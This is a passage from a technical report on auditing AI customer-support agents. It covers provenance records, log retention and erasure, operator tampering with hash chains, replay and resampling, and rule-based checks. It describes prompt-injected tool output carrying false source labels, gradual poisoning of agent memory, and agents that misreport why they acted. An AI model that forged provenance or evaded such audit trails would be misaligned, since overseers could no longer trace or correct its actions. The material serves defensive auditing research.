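| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool definitions and old notes | Hashes of each, and which notes it let in |
| Compaction | The harness summarises a long chat | Which identifiers and user constraints survived, and where the full transcript is |
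| Memory write | The agent saves a note about exceptions | Source pieces, writer, authority label and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges several notes | Source entries, authority label, and entries it replaced or revoked |
| Action | The agent pays a refund | Tool, arguments, the content behind the request, approval, and time |
| Rollback | The harness abandons a draft | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and effects it can't undo |
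| Delegation | The agent passes a task to a sub-agent | Task, content and permissions passed on, and the result |

The harness writes the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. All eight share one format with six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, step, session, time and hash of the previous record.
2. Who acted, on whose behalf, under which approval, and how many times agents have already used that approval.
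3. Identifiers, hashes and trust labels of the content that went in.
4. The same for the content that came out, with pointers to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. The checks that ran, their results, and the constraints in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie the saved state to the cache on the model server, or a note that the server hides its cache.

The third and fourth groups let an auditor trace content back to its source. The record of the 14 May refund would list the context behind the request, including the note about exceptions. A context-assembly record would show that the harness loaded this note from memory that morning. The memory-write record from 13 May would show that the note came from one message, and the observation record for that message would identify the customer as its source. If the delivery date were wrong instead, the records would lead back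 to the order tool. If all the inputs were correct and no record showed an exception, the auditor would suspect the model.

These trails are reliable only if the source labels are correct. In the rule-checking study, one planted line of text defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A customer's agent could similarly begin a message with "Source: shop manager". Matching each reply to the call that produced it fixed this problem in the study, because the harness has a record of which service it called.

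Giving a whole summary the label of its least trusted message would be too cautious, as it was for notes in memory. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

For context assembly, the log should also show which rules the harness enforced and which were only text in the prompt. In one cited study of instruction files, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching check in the harness. If the 30-day limit was only text, the auditor knows that nothing except the model could have stopped the refund.

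### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and these included approved refund-like actions, summaries and rollbacks that a careless monitor might flag. They planted faults in the other 120, with 20 of each of six kinds:

- instructions hidden in tool output that carried a false source
- constraints lost in compaction
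- notes that gained authority when the harness merged them
- approvals that an agent reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left the server's cache in place
- sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or passed on untrusted content

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI, a common standard for tracing software.

| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
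|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Standard tracing flagged so many harmless runs because it kept no lasting record of approvals. The checks that needed no model, which compared hashes and identifiers, missed 10 of the 120 faulty runs. In all 10, a summary had lost a constraint through paraphrase. Using a model to compare meaning caught most of these.

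The researchers then removed groups of fields to see which mattered. Without the labels and links between pieces of content, the share of faulty runs in which they could identify the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without the approval and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

In numbers of runs, the losses are 60, 40 and 18, which add up to the 118 runs that the full design traced correctly. Apparently each planted fault depended on only one group of fields. That is a natural result when the same people choose both the faults and the fields, but real failures are likely to be messier. At the shop, an edited page, a careless note and a lost condition could all contribute to one refund.

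The test therefore can't show how well the design would handle kinds of fault its designers didn't think of. The 98.3% figure also doesn't predict performance in use, because real faults won't divide equally into six kinds and the researchers have yet to test the design on live models in production. The design raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, which would mean about 12 false alarms a day at 500 conversations a day.

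The weakness of the tool-call log generalises more easily because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the faults. If a log omits memory writes, no analysis of it can identify which write caused a bad refund.

### What the records cost

The records in the test averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take about half a megabyte. The median time to write one was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Checking whether a summary kept every constraint takes much longer because it needs another model call.

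For the shop, 500 conversations a day with 30 transfers each would produce 15,000 records a day, or about 8 MB, which comes to 1.4 GB over six months. These records hold only hashes and pointers, so the full text takes additional space. If each transfer adds 4 kB of new text, the shop needs another 11 GB for six months, which is still cheap to store.

An agent that works by looking at web pages can't fetch yesterday's screen again, so the operator has to save the screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers with full screenshots take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. At 300 MB per thousand, the shop would need about 820 GB for six months. It could save only the part of the screen the agent used, or only what changed between images, but it would lose whatever it cropped out.

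### How long to keep them

Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text of the EU AI Act, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if its purpose requires it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, take precedence over them. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover the shop's support agent.

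The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles requiring this list no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An operator might therefore keep six months of logs that leave out the note about exceptions.

Six months may also be too short. Haeberlen and colleagues require only that a correct node checks every other node periodically, so in their system a log must last at least from one audit to the next. The shop may have no regular audits and check its logs only when somebody complains. If its payment company accepts disputes for nine months, the shop needs nine months of logs plus however far back the cause might lie.

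When an agent has memory, the cause of an action can be months old. An outsider might plant a harmless-looking claim on 10 November and add to it in small steps over the winter. The agent merges these claims into one note, and in May the note leads to a refund. If the shop deletes logs after six months, the entries from 10 November disappear on 10 May. On 14 May the auditor can read the note but can't find out who started it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that such gradual compromise may outlast the legal minimum retention period, and say that nobody yet knows how far back an operator's logs should go.

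Shah and Kathrotia base log retention on use instead of age. If part of a conversation went into persistent memory, the operator keeps that part for as long as the memory exists. When the agent merges several notes, the operator would have to keep the sources of all of them. It would also need a snapshot of the memory from the date where the deleted logs end, so that an auditor could rebuild later states from the remaining writes.

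This rule keeps the right entries, but an agent that never forgets would then hold its customers' words forever.

### Deleting personal data

The logs contain names, addresses and complaints. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for their data to be erased in many cases and requires organisations to collect no more than they need. But an append-only log is meant to prevent deletion. If a customer asked the shop to erase everything about them, removing their entries would break the chain of hashes, and an auditor couldn't tell this from tampering.

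PeerReview's formula already lets the shop delete an entry's text, because the chain contains the hash of the content, H(cₖ), rather than the content itself. The shop can keep the 32-byte hash and still verify the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, works this way. Its log stores the content encrypted. When an entry is old enough, the system clears the content, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction as a new event. The auditor can still see that a decision was made and what it was.

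However, a plain hash can reveal short pieces of personal data. British mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most a billion. Someone with the log could hash every possible number in minutes and find the one that matches. For identifiers like this, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can test guesses. But an auditor also needs the key, and if the shop destroys it, a customer who kept a copy of the chat can no longer prove that the copy matches the log.

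The shop can keep the full text in an encrypted store and erase it by destroying the key. This also makes backup copies unreadable, so the shop doesn't have to find each one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, computes each event's key from a single key for a longer period, called an epoch. Destroying only the event's key doesn't erase the text, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute that key. The epoch key also unlocks other customers' entries, so the shop can't simply destroy it for one request. A separate key for each customer would be more convenient, though some messages will mention two customers.

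Encryption and keyed hashes may not satisfy data protection law. *Agent Flight Recorder* presents destroying the keys as a technical mechanism and leaves open whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR. It says the answer depends on the country, the retention policy, and whether somebody could identify the person from the remaining data. An order number and an exact time might be enough to identify them. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping full records conflicts with data minimisation, but they don't establish which methods would leave enough evidence for an audit.

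The shop can limit the damage by choosing what to keep when it deletes a record's text. If it permanently keeps the kind of source and the approval status, an auditor in mid-June can still see that the refund relied on a note whose source was a customer and that no manager had approved it. Without the text, though, the auditor can't check whether the agent misquoted the customer when it wrote the note.

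When the shop deletes a record, it also has to delete the copies. If it erases the conversation of 13 May but keeps the note that came from it, the agent will keep acting on a claim whose origin nobody can check. The records of each note's source would help the shop find these copies, including summaries and merged entries.

An auditor usually needs much less than the shop has logged. A Merkle tree, like the one used to commit to a corpus, lets the shop hand over one customer's entries and prove that they belong to the log without revealing the rest. *Mandato* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, stores only hashes of sensitive tool arguments, so the operator can disclose the values later if a dispute arises. Pustozerova and colleagues see another reason to separate logging from disclosure. An attacker could cause an incident on purpose, hoping that the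 mandatory report would reveal a company's secrets.

### Who holds the log

Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify, which protects it from a misbehaving model or a stranger's hidden instructions. Their threat model, the list of attacks a design has to withstand, excludes a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store.

An operator with full access can rewrite a hash chain with little effort. To hide the 14 May refund, the shop changes the entry, then recomputes its hash and every later one, so the new chain is consistent. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, also excludes this case for a log on a personal computer, because an owner with full control can stop the logging program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree of hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that an append-only log under the operator's control still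 requires trust in the operator.

Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They say signed logs, the highest level, let outsiders verify the record without relying on the original system. As with receipts for tool calls, that is true only if somebody else holds the signing key or a copy of the signatures.

The usual solution is for an outsider to hold the latest hash. The *aiAuthZ* system provides it on request, so an operator can put it in a public log or in storage that doesn't allow changes. *Mandato* has a timestamping service sign regular checkpoints. Its planned version would use a service qualified under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, so the law would presume that the checkpoints were intact.

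The longer the interval between checkpoints, the more time the shop has to alter its log. If it hands over a hash every hour on the hour, it has until 15:00 to rewrite the record of a refund that its agent paid at 14:32. It can also keep two versions of the log, which outsiders would notice only if they compared hashes. And a hash contains no text, so if the shop destroys the log after a complaint, an outsider with the hash can prove that something is missing but can't recover it. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that detecting that an attacker has deleted a log's latest entries requires copies on another machine. A third party could hold an encrypted copy of the log, with the key split between the shop and somebody the customer trusts.

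None of this reveals an event that the harness never recorded. For refunds, an auditor can compare the shop's log with the payment company's own list, and any refund that appears only on that list is evidence that the log is incomplete. Notes in memory have no second record, because nobody outside the shop sees them. If the shop writes a note by hand and leaves it out of the log, an auditor may not detect it without rebuilding the memory from an earlier snapshot.

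Zhang points out that the Act's logging rules assume a central provider, whereas someone who runs an agent on their own computer is provider, user and overseer at once. A local log can show that person what the agent did. But if the agent sends a false claim to the shop, the shop has no reason to trust a log that the agent's owner could have rewritten, unless the owner had been sending hashes of the log to somebody else before the dispute began.

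## What replay can and cannot check

With a complete log of 14 May, an auditor can rerun the disputed conversation and compare the result with the record. "Replay" can mean several procedures, which differ in what the auditor reruns and what they take from the log.

| Procedure | Model | Tools | What a difference from the log can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | The log supplies its replies | The log supplies their outputs | The harness, the configuration or the rebuilt state differs |
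| Live rerun | Runs again | Run again | The model drew another reply, the agent changed, or the world changed |
| Controlled replay | Runs again | A frozen copy of the environment answers | The model drew another reply, or the agent changed |

PeerReview did not need these distinctions, because the nodes it checks are deterministic.

### Recorded replay

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that runs agents from an append-only log of events. During a run, it saves every model reply under a hash of the whole request, which includes the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It saves every tool output under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. On replay, the code around the model runs again, and whenever it makes a request with a known hash, ActiveGraph returns the saved answer.

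In permissive mode, a request that matches no recorded request goes to the live model, and the new reply enters the log of the new run. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. An auditor needs strict mode, because permissive replay would carry on past a difference with a mixture of old and new replies. Suppose the request logged on 14 May contained a 60-day returns page, and the auditor replays it with the agreed 30-day page. The new request has a different hash, so strict replay stops there and exposes the edited page.

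Strict replay also fails if the harness reads the clock and puts the current date in the prompt, because a replay on a later day would build a different request. Nakajima requires the code to take the time from the recorded event and to avoid random numbers and outside calls that bypass ActiveGraph. Nothing enforces these rules in advance, so a programmer may discover a violation only when a strict replay fails.

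In Nakajima's example, an agent researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced logs that were identical byte for byte. The example uses saved model and tool responses and never contacts a model, so the identical logs show only that the surrounding software repeats exactly. Nakajima claims determinism only for replaying an existing log.

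This matters if the model requested the refund in error, with nothing in the context to justify it. Recorded replay rebuilds that context, looks up its hash, returns the saved refund request and matches the log at every step. It would also match if the provider had swapped the model without changing its name, or if somebody at the shop had typed the reply into the log. Like the weather station in PeerReview, the model is outside the part that the auditor checks.

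Recorded replay gives exact results for the things it can check. Suppose the agreed harness enforces a courier check before any refund above $200. If the harness blocks the recorded request for $400 during replay, but the payment went through according to the log, the shop was running different code. An auditor can check the agent's memory in the same way, by replaying its logged writes.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can find the files that a replay needs. In its system, QuantHarness, agents write stock-trading strategies, a model called the Judge reviews each finished strategy, and the harness then freezes the approved version. The researchers used 44 run records from 30 tasks. In 16 of the records, nobody had changed the strategy after approval. In 14, the researchers had altered it and the harness had refused to freeze it. In the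 other 14, a weakened harness had frozen the altered version.

GPT-5.5 acted as the auditor and could make at most twelve look-ups per record. A program then reran the validation and the test on past market data, and reconstructed the decision to freeze. All 44 replays succeeded when the files were organised by stage, linked and indexed by purpose. None succeeded when the same files were labelled only with numbers, or when the auditor had only the final files.

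The numbered files contained the same evidence, but the auditor found only 43.2% of what it was asked for. Only the organised version let it fetch several files in one look-up, so an auditor with more look-ups might have managed without the index. The replays also used the Judge's saved verdict without rechecking it, so they could show that the harness had frozen a file the Judge never approved, but not that the Judge had approved a bad strategy.

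### Live reruns

An auditor could instead start the agent again in June, give it the customer's message and let it call the real tools. By then the order record shows that the shop has already refunded the kettle, and a manager may have withdrawn the exception. If the agent refuses, the reason may be the earlier refund. If it agrees, the customer gets another $400 unless the auditor has disabled the payment. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on recording software for agents, calls rerunning a hosted agent a new experiment rather than a reproduction.

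Results can vary even when the world stays the same. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by groups of agents working on web tasks and ran each task again three times. The same failure recurred in 67.97% of the reruns, even with the temperature set to zero, which means the software picks the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. When they served the recorded replies up to a chosen step and let the agents continue live from there, the figure rose to 80.78%. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 41.42% of cases with full reruns and 52.43% with the recorded beginning.

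About a third of full reruns missed a real failure, so one clean rerun does little to show that an agent is free of the fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that reruns vary because hosted servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes how calculations are rounded, and because some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

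### Freezing the environment

In a controlled replay, the model runs live, but the tools answer from a frozen copy of the world as it was on 14 May. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a list of saved answers is not enough, because the agent may make a call it didn't make the first time. The shop's agent looked up the order and paid. In a replay, it might check the courier's tracking page first, and the log has no answer to that call.

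The auditor needs a rule for unrecorded calls before starting, and the obvious rules all distort the result. Suppose that in 100 runs the copy pays immediately 60 times and checks the courier 40 times, and that it would always refuse after a true answer from the courier. If the auditor discards every run with an unrecorded call, the reported refund rate will be 100% instead of 60%. Returning an error message makes the agent react to a fault that did not exist on 14 May, and calling the real courier returns current data instead of the data from that day. A saved copy of the courier's data would be best, though the shop is unlikely to have one. The auditor also has to reset the environment after each run, or a refund paid in the first run will already be on record in the second.

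Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two invented finance jobs with simulated tools, one triaging suspicious transactions and the other handling faulty data records. On the data job, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On the transactions job, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools more often than its decision, on 92% of cases compared with 86%.

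One data record contained a negative trade price. All three of Claude's runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed the difference. Even the matching decisions are uncertain, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision from the model's reply, and the logs don't record when that happened.

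The percentages also depend on how many times each model ran each case. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The study ran hosted models three times per case and local ones eight times, so their scores are not directly comparable.

A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), also recorded the arguments and results of each call, and tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 with three runs per case. On average, 95.1% of a case's runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 94.2% with Claude Sonnet 5 gave the case's most common decision, while 51.5% and 45.0% followed its most common path. With three runs, the path score cannot fall below 33%, so the same path rarely recurred in full.

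Some of this variation is only wording, but some affects what the agent learns. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In one run it phrased its search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases.

Agreement between runs cannot show that the records are complete either. Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from 48 records of repeated runs, and the agreement score stayed perfect because the calls were missing from all the records. Comparing them with a second record, made by the program that sends out the calls, exposed all 48 deletions.

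An auditor who expects the shop's agent to repeat its whole path will therefore constantly find mismatches, even if it is exactly the agreed agent. A better test is how often the agreed agent takes the disputed action.

### Sampling one decision 300 times

The auditor restores the logged context as it stood just before the refund request and samples the reference model's next reply many times, without carrying out any of the replies. Each sample stops after one reply, so the auditor needs no new tool outputs.

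Suppose the context contains the 30-day limit, the correct delivery date and no exception, and that none of 300 samples requests a refund. If the model's true refund rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true refund rate is p, the chance of seeing no refunds in 300 independent samples is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01. If the rate were above about 1%, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no refunds, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The bound covers only immediate refunds. A sample that checks the courier first might still lead to a refund later.

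The result makes the 14 May refund unusual for the agreed model. The shop may have been running a different model, somebody may have forged the reply, or the model server may have kept text from an abandoned draft, which sampling on a fresh server would not reproduce. The refund could also have happened by chance. If the true rate is 0.5% and the shop gets 1,000 late requests a year, the agreed agent will grant about five of them. Those are the ones people dispute, so the auditor didn't choose this conversation at random. Counting refunds over all the late requests would be a better test of whether the model had changed. Forty refunds in a year would be very unlikely even at a rate of 1%.

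The count also depends on where the auditor restarts the agent. Shah describes a support agent that reads a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a confirmation. If the auditor restores the context after the agent has announced the refund, nearly all 300 samples may request the payment, which would not show why the agent decided to pay.

Shah therefore resamples each step in turn many times, letting the run continue to the end each time. Resampling an early step also redoes all the later ones, so even a harmless first look-up can seem to have caused the refund. To correct for this, Shah picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes how often the refund happens. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step example with a known cause, but Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, not real ones with side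 effects.

### With and without the note

Now suppose the context also contains the note saying that a manager allows exceptions for this customer. The auditor can leave the note in, take it out or correct it before sampling. The counts below are invented and assume a stricter model than the one in the earlier example.

| Change before sampling | Refunds in 300 samples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
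| None | 285 | Did the agent act as agreed, given its memory? |
| Note removed | 0 | Did the refund depend on the note? |
| Note changed to "customer says a manager agreed" | 15 | Would a more accurate note have prevented most such refunds? |

With the note in place, the agreed agent would normally issue the refund, so the model did not deviate on 14 May. With the note removed, the refund rate is again at most about 1%. An auditor who reported only this figure as a test of the agent's conduct would wrongly blame the model, because the model had the note that day. A shop that wanted to blame its model provider would have a reason to remove the note before the replay, so the parties should agree on the question before anyone starts sampling.

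The second row shows that the note led to the refund, and the third suggests that the agent's wording mattered. Neither shows whether a manager really agreed. If one did, the refund was correct and the note worked as intended.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to every memory an agent retrieves. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, and another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials. Judging the memories by their text would probably have identified the wrong one.

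The researchers have a model rewrite a memory to remove the suspect instruction and keep the harmless facts. Deleting the whole memory might also remove something useful, such as the customer's address. Because the rewriting model decides which part is suspect, an auditor should check its edits. The runs with the original and rewritten memory continue from the same saved state with the same random seed, and the researchers repeat each pair and take the majority result.

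The number of model calls grows with the number of memories. For five notes, the shop's auditor would need 300 samples with all of them present and 300 more with each one removed in turn, or 1,800 calls. Run one after another at ten seconds each, these would take five hours, which is acceptable for a disputed refund but not for every customer message. For live use, Pan and colleagues train a smaller model to predict the test's outcome without running it. An auditor would still want the real test, because a prediction of what a note would have done is weak evidence for blaming anyone.

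The same method works for retrieved documents. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten search results, keeps the logged run up to that step, and replays the agent from there. It attributes any later difference to the missing document alone. But if the model samples its replies, the difference could also be due to chance, unless the researchers repeat each version often enough to rule that out.

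Removing items one at a time can also mislead when two causes combine. Suppose the agent pays 95% of the time when it has both the note and the old December returns page, and never when it has only one. Removing either lowers the rate by 95 points, so the two effects add up to 190 points, twice the real total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. Here it gives each item 47.5 points. In an artificial test by Shah where two steps had to fail together, this method gave estimates of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the equal shares built into the test.

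The opposite mistake happens when the same claim is stored twice. If a summary repeats the note and the auditor removes only one of them, the agent still pays, so each looks harmless. The auditor has to remove all the copies at once, which requires records of where each one came from.

### Checking the log against rules

An auditor can also check the log against written rules, without a reference model. CATS, a network storage service that predates PeerReview, detects faults by checking its logs against rules for how that service should behave. Haeberlen and colleagues preferred replay for PeerReview because such rules can be hard to write and maintain for a complex system.

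For an AI agent the choice is less clear, because the reference copy may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agreed model pays 285 out of 300 late refunds because of a careless note, resampling will correctly show that the agent behaved as agreed. A rule that allows no refund after 30 days without a manager's recorded approval would still correctly flag the payment. But a rule detects only what somebody thought to write down, and it is hard to write a rule for whether a reply was misleading.

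Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, build a compensation scheme on such rules. The company that provides the agent promises in advance that the agent will keep certain rules, and puts money into an escrow account on a blockchain, a shared ledger that it can't rewrite. Each rule is a small program

φ(T; θ)

where T is the log of tool calls and permissions and θ holds the settings, such as the 30-day limit. The program returns "satisfied" or "violated", and always gives the same answer for the same log. The provider publishes hashes of φ and θ, so it can't relax the limit afterwards. If a user files a claim and an independent verifier finds a violation, the escrow pays the user. If the provider doesn't produce a log that matches its earlier hashes within three days, it loses the claim, so destroying the evidence doesn't help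 it.

They tested the rules on 709 runs that contained violations, taken from three benchmarks, and detected at least one violation in 451 (63.6%). Many of the misses occurred because a permission existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The researchers then changed two of the harnesses to record more as structured data, for example by giving the agent a tool that requests permission and records the answer. With these changes, the rules detected violations in 566 runs (79.8%), while false alarms rose from 20 to 22 of the 298 runs without violations.

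The method would probably do worse for a shop than the overall figure suggests. Of the 709 runs, 427 came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the rules detected 93% even with the original records. The researchers had written those rules with the benchmark's attacks in mind, and one rule, for example, forbade messages containing a particular phishing link. In the benchmark closest to the refund case, where agents serve airline and retail customers, better records raised detection from 49 of 274 violating runs (18%) to 164 (60%), but the rules still missed the other 40%.

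That benchmark's labels for which runs broke a policy are also imperfect. They come from a majority vote of three language models, which matched human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

Some false alarms, like the misses, came from a lack of structured data. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients. At the shop, the same error could occur if a manager approved a late refund in a chat message. An approval button that writes to the log would prevent it.

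Hua and colleagues assume that the provider has installed their recording software correctly and that the log contains what the tools returned. A wrong delivery date from the order tool would therefore satisfy the rule, just as it passes replay.
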